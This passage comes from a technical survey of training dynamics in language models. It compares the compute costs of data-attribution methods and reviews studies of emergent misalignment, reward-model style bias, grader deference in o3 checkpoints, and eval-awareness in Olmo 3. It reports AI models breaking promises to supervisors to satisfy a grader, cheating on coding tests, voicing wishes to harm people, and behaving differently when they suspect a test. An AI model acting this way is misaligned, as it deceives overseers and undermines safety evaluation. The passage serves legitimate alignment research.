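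*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) applied this method at successive checkpoints, in a toy model and in language models. The influence of one example on another changed during training, sometimes from helpful to harmful, and peaked when the model moved from one stage of learning to the next. A score from the final checkpoint can therefore miss text that mattered early. The score can also be computed at a checkpoint from before the model trained on the text, where it measures the effect of adding a little of that text to the data.

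### What each method costs

The table compares the methods as if each were used to score all 146 million training sequences for Pythia's 410-million-parameter model. One unit of compute equals the original training run, which took 2,540 A100-hours.

| Method | What it needs from training | Compute, one query | Compute, 500 queries | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datamodels | 300,000 runs on half the data | 150,000 | 150,000 | Outputs only |
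| TracIn | 6 checkpoints | 6 | 6 | 5 GB |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | Final weights | 1 | 1 | 7 GB |
| TRAK | 10 runs on half the data | 15 | 15 | 12 TB |
| SOURCE | 6 checkpoints | 6 | 6 | 20 to 40 GB |
| MAGIC | Everything needed to replay the run | 3 to 5 | 1,500 to 2,500 | 0.1 to 2 TB |
| Bayesian influence functions | 1 checkpoint, 1,000 samples | 330 | 330 | 0.6 TB |

These figures count only arithmetic and omit smaller items such as fitting the curvature matrix. Methods that need a separate gradient for every example often run much slower than the arithmetic suggests. On CIFAR-10, MAGIC took 15 minutes on one A100 for a single query, and Ilyas and Engstrom report that TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower.

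### The best scores so far

Quirke and colleagues compared four methods by fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retraining it 400 times. TrackStar, the last in the table, is a version of influence functions that compresses gradients to handle very large datasets.

| Method | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 |

Part of the gap comes from the kind of test. MAGIC predicts what happens to one model when the seed stays the same, and its developers test it that way, while the older methods aim to predict the average over seeds. In a similar task, Vary and colleagues got 0.464 from EK-FAC when they averaged the attribution scores over ten models and the retrained outputs over five seeds. MAGIC's near-perfect score does not mean that the same documents would matter as much in a run with another seed. Checking this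 would require replaying several runs, each at three to five times the compute of training.

MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data is removed, because it extrapolates linearly from the original run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports that MAGIC's score on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.909 with 1% of the images removed to 0.778 with 5% removed. For a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on short stories, the score stayed above 0.99 at both percentages.

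The same team tried to reduce the computation needed for many queries. One backward pass through training can measure any weighted combination of queries, so they chose combinations that give as much information as possible about the whole set. On the language model with 1% of the data removed, their best method scored 0.39 with 50 passes for 500 queries and 0.55 with 100 passes. Each pass also needs an extra forward calculation through training. These scores are well below MAGIC's, so a researcher who cares about only a few queries will get better results by running MAGIC on those.

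### Checks on larger language models

Researchers have run retraining tests on models with billions of parameters, but only for fine-tuning. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. MAGIC scored 0.97 when they removed 1% of the data, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance.

Quirke and colleagues scaled MAGIC to 7 billion parameters. They took a Deep Ignorance model, whose pretraining data had been filtered to remove dangerous biology, and fine-tuned it with LoRA on 130 million tokens, mostly of biosecurity-related text. They then scored every token by its effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

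This is good evidence that the highest-scoring tokens matter, though it does not test the rest of the ranking. Random removal is also an easy baseline to beat. A keyword filter for biological terms might have found many of the same tokens without any replay, and comparing MAGIC with such a filter would show how much MAGIC adds.

The check was feasible because 130 million tokens is less than a two-thousandth of the text in a Pythia run. A full retraining test of pretraining is realistic only for the smallest models. With both of the corrections that Vary and colleagues propose, 32 subsets and two seeds per subset might be enough. For Pythia's 70-million-parameter model, those 64 runs would take about 16,300 A100-hours and cost $27,000, compared with $209,000 for the standard 500 runs. The corrections might work less well in pretraining, where nobody has measured the ratio of seed noise to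 data effects. But a team would need to train the 64 models only once, and if it published them, other researchers could test later attribution methods on them. DataDecide's public runs on 25 datasets already allow this kind of comparison for whole datasets, though not for single documents.

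## Fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning runs as a cheaper subject

Quirke and colleagues could afford to retrain a 7-billion-parameter model because they changed only its fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a small set of examples. By the usual formula, fine-tuning a model of that size on 3 million tokens takes 6 × 7 billion × 3 million, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁷, operations. At the efficiency of the Pythia runs, this takes 25 minutes on one A100 and costs 70 cents. Ai2 pretrained an Olmo 3 model of the same size on 5.9 trillion tokens, which takes about two million times as much compute. Fifty fine-tuning seeds would take 21 A100-hours and cost $35.

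### Small files and expensive measurements

With its optimizer state, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 84 GB, which is more than an 80 GB A100 can hold. Many teams therefore use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights *W* and trains two thin matrices beside them:

new weights = *W* + (α/*r*) *BA*

*B* has *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows, and α is a fixed scaling number. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank *r* is 32, *A* and *B* together hold 262,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in *W*. Adapters on every attention and MLP matrix of a typical 7-billion-parameter model hold about 80 million numbers, or 160 MB at half precision. Fifty runs with 40 checkpoints each would take up 28 TB as full copies of the model and 320 GB as adapters. LoRA also reduces the arithmetic by about a third, because it doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights.

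Measurement now takes more compute than training. The ratio of the two is *K* × *S* ÷ *D*, and *D* is a few million tokens here instead of hundreds of billions. Forward passes over a million tokens at each of 40 checkpoints take more than four times as much compute as the fine-tuning run. One estimate of the local learning coefficient, using the chains budgeted earlier for Pythia-1B, would take 44 times as much.

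Compute still limits the number of seeds for larger models. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used LoRA to train various undesirable behaviors into models, with five seeds per setting for models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. The team had enough compute for only one seed per setting at 70 billion parameters.

### Why reinforcement learning takes more compute

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training text. It makes several attempts at each task, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating a token adds one forward pass, so each token needs only a third more arithmetic than in fine-tuning. But a run needs far more tokens, because each attempt gets only one score, whereas fine-tuning provides a training signal at every token of an example.

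A reinforcement-learning run might train a 7-billion-parameter model for 500 steps, with 64 tasks per step and 16 attempts of 2,000 tokens at each task. It would generate about a billion tokens and require 5.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 450 times as many as the fine-tuning run. At Pythia's efficiency, it would take 190 A100-hours and cost $315. The actual time and cost would be higher because GPUs are less efficient when they generate text one token at a time.

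At the largest scale, reinforcement learning now uses more compute than pretraining on balance, much of it for generating attempts, according to Lambert (2026) in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*. For example, Reflection AI pretrained its model Beam for just under four weeks on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, then ran reinforcement learning for four weeks on 10,500 of them, with over 100 million attempts. The reinforcement learning took about 7 million GPU-hours, or at most about four minutes of GPU time per attempt.

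Researchers may need fewer checkpoints to study reinforcement learning. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that a single direction of change in each weight matrix accounted for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning, and that change in this direction grew almost linearly during training. In tests with eight models and seven algorithms, researchers could therefore predict later checkpoints from early ones. The result concerns reasoning scores, and a rare behaviour could develop less regularly.

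Reinforcement-learning runs with different seeds can diverge even when the starting weights and the order of the tasks are fixed, because the model's attempts are sampled randomly. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model 60 times on the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model rated itself from 0 to 9, and this rating was the reward. Some of the trained models wrote that they had feelings, one wrote that it was loyal to the Party, and others produced strings of hyphenated words. Zhong calls it a toy project, and it is an extreme case because a model that sets its own reward can reinforce whatever it happens to output early on. The runs would probably differ less if a grader with fixed standards set the reward.

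### Emergent misalignment in 43 steps

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that its answers to unrelated questions also expressed a wish to harm people. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when a model learns broadly bad behaviour from narrow data. Turner and colleagues reported the same year that it arises suddenly during fine-tuning. If so, a few closely spaced checkpoints should show when it arises and what else changes at that point.

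Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for it in 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code, using rank-32 adapters and two seeds. At 500 tokens per example, this would be 2.7 million tokens, close to the run costed above. As a control, they trained the same models on secure code. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The gap in the table is the average score after secure code minus the average after insecure code. The last two columns give the latest checkpoint at which the gap was not yet statistically significant.

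| Model | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed | Last safe step, first seed | Last safe step, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 3.06 | 4.42 | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | 24 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99, not significant | 2.06 | | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671B) | 1.34, not significant | 2.29 | | 36 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34, not significant | 1.00 | | 32 |

The other seven models showed no significant effect with either seed, and only the first two showed it with both. The remaining three showed it with only one seed, so a one-seed study could have put them in either group. The division between the groups is also not sharp, since a gap of 1.02 counts as misalignment for one model and a gap of 0.99 does not for another.

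On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task by the last safe step. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the misalignment comes from training past the point where the task is learned, and that stopping early prevents it. The evidence that the misalignment starts late is weaker than the evidence that it varies between seeds, because a gap that grows steadily from the first step would also take time to become significant. DeepSeek-V3.1's gaps are larger and become significant at the first checkpoint after step 8. A steady rise would produce this too, although the published curve for one of its seeds stays near zero until then and drops sharply afterwards.

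The timing is also coarse, because the checkpoints are several steps apart in a run of only 43 steps. The paper gives the spacing as five steps, but the safe steps it lists are all multiples of four. For a 7-billion-parameter model, saving the adapter at all 43 steps would take only about 7 GB. Most of the extra work would be generating and scoring 720 completions at each step.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on whether the adapter's weights reveal the transition. The team fine-tuned models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour while tracking the direction of the adapter's weights and the size of the gradients. Both sometimes changed abruptly, but these changes did not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour. The model's internal drift also went back and forth regardless of which way the behaviour was changing. The team suspects that some of the apparent misalignment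 is an artifact of the data and evaluation. A sudden change in the adapter in one run is therefore poor evidence of a general mechanism until it recurs with other seeds and data.

### Retraining a reward model on reweighted data

Cheap runs also allow researchers to test a claim about training data by changing the data and training again. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, did this with reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. A reward model learns from pairs of answers, one of which people preferred, by minimizing

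loss = −log σ(*r*(preferred answer) − *r*(rejected answer))

where *r* is the model's score and σ turns the difference into a probability. Such models tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers. On the Hard part of a benchmark called RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, a reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 9B was right only 42.4% of the time. On the Easy part, where the right answer is the more elaborate one, it scored 87.6%.

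The team used susceptibilities, estimated by sampling weights near the trained model, to predict how each of 74,508 training pairs affected the losses on the parts of RM-Bench. Pair *j* then received the weight

ρⱼ = 1 + α*s*ⱼ

where *s*ⱼ is large if more weight on the pair should reduce the reliance on style, and α sets the strength of the change. About 5% of the weights came out negative. For those pairs, the team swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

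Retraining with these weights raised the Hard score by 14.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2 over five seeds. The Easy score fell by 14.0 points, so overall accuracy hardly changed, although the model depended less on style. Retraining closed the gap between the Easy and Hard scores in chat but left it unchanged in code.

Having a weight for every pair helped Wang and colleagues explain one side effect, a fall in Easy accuracy from 96% to 52% on harmless requests that only sound dangerous. They suspected the cause was pairs in which people had preferred a full answer to a short refusal, since a model that learns to discount length will tend to favour the refusal. They found 2,112 such pairs, and a further retraining confirmed that these accounted for most of the drop. A simpler method that weighted pairs only by length did far worse, so the susceptibilities captured more than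 length. However, the team used the same benchmark to define the weights and measure the result, and it consulted its second benchmark when choosing the settings.

If a pair averages 1,000 tokens, one pass through the data takes about 13 A100-hours, or $22, for the 9-billion-parameter model. Computing the susceptibilities probably took much more compute, because each sample needs a forward pass over all the pairs. The weights from the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly reduced it in Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers who have already computed such weights may therefore be able to reuse them on a larger model, paying only for the retraining.

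### Growing deference to the grader in o3

A model that learns to satisfy its grader behaves the same as one that learns to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart and applies it to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training.

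They used fine-tuning as the measuring instrument. One copy of a checkpoint trains on invented articles, memos and manuals in which the grader rewards one style of code, such as double quotation marks, and OpenAI's leadership wants single ones. A second copy trains on documents with the preferences reversed. If *p*₁ is how often the first copy writes double quotes and *p*₂ how often the second does, the pull of the grader is

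gap = log(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)) − log(*p*₂/(1 − *p*₂))

An earlier version gave the model a preference for the grader alone. It failed because models inferred that all the authorities wanted the same things.

Each checkpoint needed 36 fine-tuned copies, one for each combination of three style features, six pairings of four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law) and two directions. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens. OpenAI has not published o3's size, but on a 7-billion-parameter model the 144 runs across all checkpoints would take about 400 A100-hours and cost $660. The evaluations involved roughly 150,000 coding attempts per checkpoint, so they may well have needed more compute than the fine-tuning.

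The gap in favour of the grader over every other authority grew from the early to the late checkpoints, averaged over 14 coding evaluations. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints simply learn the documents better. The increase was clear on two of the team's four main evaluations, and the results were mixed on the other two.

The effect was larger in a version about honesty, where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

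| Checkpoint | Promise broken, grader said to reward completion | Promise broken, grader said to reward honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they primed the model with the general idea of honesty. Comparing the two columns accounts for this effect, but the 40% is not an estimate of how often the original checkpoint breaks promises.

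Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, and it mostly identified the right one. The one exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests, the method measured an average shift towards the grader of 33 percentage points before that training and 86 after it.

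The team points out that all of the o3 evidence comes from one reinforcement-learning run. Each combination of feature, pairing and direction also had only one fine-tuned copy, so the error bars are narrow because there were many coding attempts, and they leave out variation between fine-tuning seeds. Agreement between the three style features partly makes up for the missing seeds. The study doesn't show how much the trend would differ in a second run of o3.

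An outsider, vigji (2026), has since applied the method to public Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* reports no such effect. Olmo's training may not produce deference to the grader, or the setup may have failed to detect it. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times before the measurement worked, and they warn that a null result on a new model could come from a poor setup. Running the same recipe on an Olmo model deliberately trained to cheat would show whether it can detect the effect there. vigji has published the code, documents and adapters, which makes that test much easier.

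### When Olmo 3 starts to mention being tested

A model's reasoning sometimes includes remarks that a request may be a test. Models refuse harmful requests more often when this happens, which can inflate their safety scores. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* used Ai2's public checkpoints to find out which stage of training produces these remarks. An earlier study had found about twice as many in Olmo 3.1 32B Think as in Olmo 3, and the only difference between the two models is that Olmo 3.1 had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning.

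The study gave every checkpoint the same 444 harmful or adversarial prompts, collected eight answers to each, and used a language model to check the answers for remarks about being tested.

| Stage | Checkpoints | Remarks about being tested |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5 | In at most about 1.2% of reasoning texts |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Several | Common, falling slightly during the stage |
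| Preference optimization | 1 | Sharply fewer |
| Reinforcement learning | 10, from step 50 to 2,300 | Rise by about half on average |

The fine-tuning data explain part of the pattern. Among 6,735 safety prompts that appear in the data for both stages, 21% of the example answers for supervised fine-tuning contain such a remark, compared with 8% of the preferred answers and 1.6% of the rejected ones in preference optimization. Supervised fine-tuning on these answers would teach the model to make the remarks. Preference optimization should teach this too, since the remarks are more common in the preferred answers, but they became rarer during that stage. The study suggests that this happened because the overall rate is lower in the preference data. A commenter objected that preference optimization responds to the difference between the two answers, so the overall rate should not matter. The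 question can't be settled with only one checkpoint for the whole preference-optimization stage.

The rise during reinforcement learning can't be explained from the data in the same way, because Ai2 did not release the attempts the model trained on. The rise was uneven, but the ups and downs came at similar steps on all five benchmarks, which suggests they reflect real changes in the model more than noise in the scores.

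There is also an unexplained jump before post-training begins, from about 1% at the last pretraining checkpoint tested to about 15% in the released base model. A reader of the study tested the checkpoints in between and traced most of the jump to the stage that trains the model to handle longer texts. Nobody had planned this analysis, but because the checkpoints were public, the reader could do it without any training.

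If answers average 1,000 tokens, testing the ten reinforcement-learning checkpoints takes about 75 A100-hours, or $120, even at a tenth of Pythia's efficiency. Repeating Ai2's extra three weeks of reinforcement learning with a second seed would cost around $350,000 at the H100 rate, so the steps at which the remarks became more common are known from only one run, as they are for o3.

### Why a trait spreads

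Simple mathematics explains part of what these runs show. Suppose a fraction *p* of a model's attempts have some trait, such as reasoning about the grader. Attempts with the trait earn an average reward of *R*₁ and the others earn *R*₀. If one adjustable number θ controls the trait, with *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the gradient of the average reward is

push on θ = *p*(1 − *p*)(*R*₁ − *R*₀)

Reinforcement learning makes a trait more common if it raises the reward, but the strength of this push also depends on how common the trait already is. The push is 25 times as strong at a frequency of 50% as at 1%, and there is none at zero. Small differences early in a run can therefore grow, and the checkpoint that reinforcement learning starts from matters a great deal. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores this effect.

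The variety of tasks also affects which behaviours a run reinforces. In a run with 100 equally common kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can be reinforced in only 1% of the attempts, while working out what the grader rewards can help on all of them. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training should therefore favour reward-seeking, even if such reasoning is very rare at the start, as long as the tasks are varied enough to make up for that.

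Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, turns such arguments into a formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and the team tested it on several training pipelines. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward. Testing this requires runs that differ only in how varied their tasks are, with several seeds at each level of variety. The o3 checkpoints aren't enough because they come from a single run on one mixture of tasks.

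### Releasing an ability or forming one

Like runs branched from a checkpoint, fine-tuning runs with different seeds start from the same pretrained model, so they show how much fine-tuning varies but not how much pretraining does. For small models, separating the two sources of variation is cheap. Fine-tuning each of the ten 410-million-parameter PolyPythias models five times on 3 million tokens would take about 75 minutes in total on one A100 and cost $2. This approach wouldn't work for emergent misalignment, because Schreiber and Goldstein found it consistently only above 200 billion parameters, and no public suite has repeated pretraining runs of models that large.

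A more basic objection is that a run of 43 steps may only bring out what the model already learned in pretraining. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) supports this view. A model's activations on the test questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, could be used to predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) raise the same doubt about reinforcement learning, which may mostly make a model more likely to give answers that the base model could already produce. The formula above also supports this doubt, since a behaviour that never occurs is never reinforced. Rewards unrelated to correctness have raised the maths scores of some Qwen models almost as much as accurate rewards did, while OLMo and Llama models gained little. Such rewards are unlikely to teach mathematics, so those Qwen models probably had the skill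 beforehand.

A sudden change during fine-tuning is weak evidence about how abilities form in pretraining. This matters less for many safety questions, which are about how the model people will use behaves, because post-training has a large influence on that behaviour. OpenAI reports evidence that a small amount of reinforcement-learning data can instil traits such as honesty and openness to correction. In Olmo 3, remarks about being tested were nearly absent during pretraining and common by the end of training. A developer who wants to prevent such remarks has to look at the later stages, whether those stages create the trait or bring out one that was already there.

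Applying the same fine-tuning to a series of pretraining checkpoints can also test the two accounts against each other. If fine-tuning only releases a trait, it should fail on early checkpoints and start to work at a later one. Fine-tuning 20 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B on 3 million tokens each would take about eight A100-hours and cost $14 per seed. An early checkpoint may also fail because it can't yet write coherent answers, so the test needs a second, harmless trait for comparison.

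### What outsiders can repeat

| Study | Starting point | Can outsiders repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 12 open models and GPT-4o | Yes, but OpenAI gives no access to GPT-4o's checkpoints |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, public preference data | Yes |
| Zhong | Qwen3.5-2B | Yes |
| *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* | Ai2's public checkpoints | Yes |
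| Højmark and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b | Open weights | Yes, except for the versions Redwood Research trained to cheat |
| Højmark and colleagues, o3 | Four private checkpoints | No |

A model with public weights can still be hard to fine-tune because of its size. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion parameters, so its weights alone take up 1.3 TB at half precision. Holding them in GPU memory takes at least 17 A100s, however short the fine-tuning run.

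For reinforcement learning, outsiders mostly have to use Olmo or train something themselves. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3.1 7B RL-Zero Math* describes a family of models released specifically for studying this kind of training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* instead reports a new training run, in which a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model was placed in environments where it could cheat, and plots its rates of cheating and misalignment at successive steps. Olmo's fine-tuning data is also public, and according to Ai2, the interpretability company Goodfire used it to trace unwanted behaviour to individual examples in the preference data and to test targeted fixes.

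Outsiders can't reproduce the scale of o3's training. If deference to the grader appears only after very long reinforcement learning on varied tasks, as the theory suggests it might, a small public run could show no effect even if the theory is right. OpenAI could partly solve this problem without releasing any weights by fine-tuning a fixed set of checkpoints on data that outside researchers submit and returning the models' answers.
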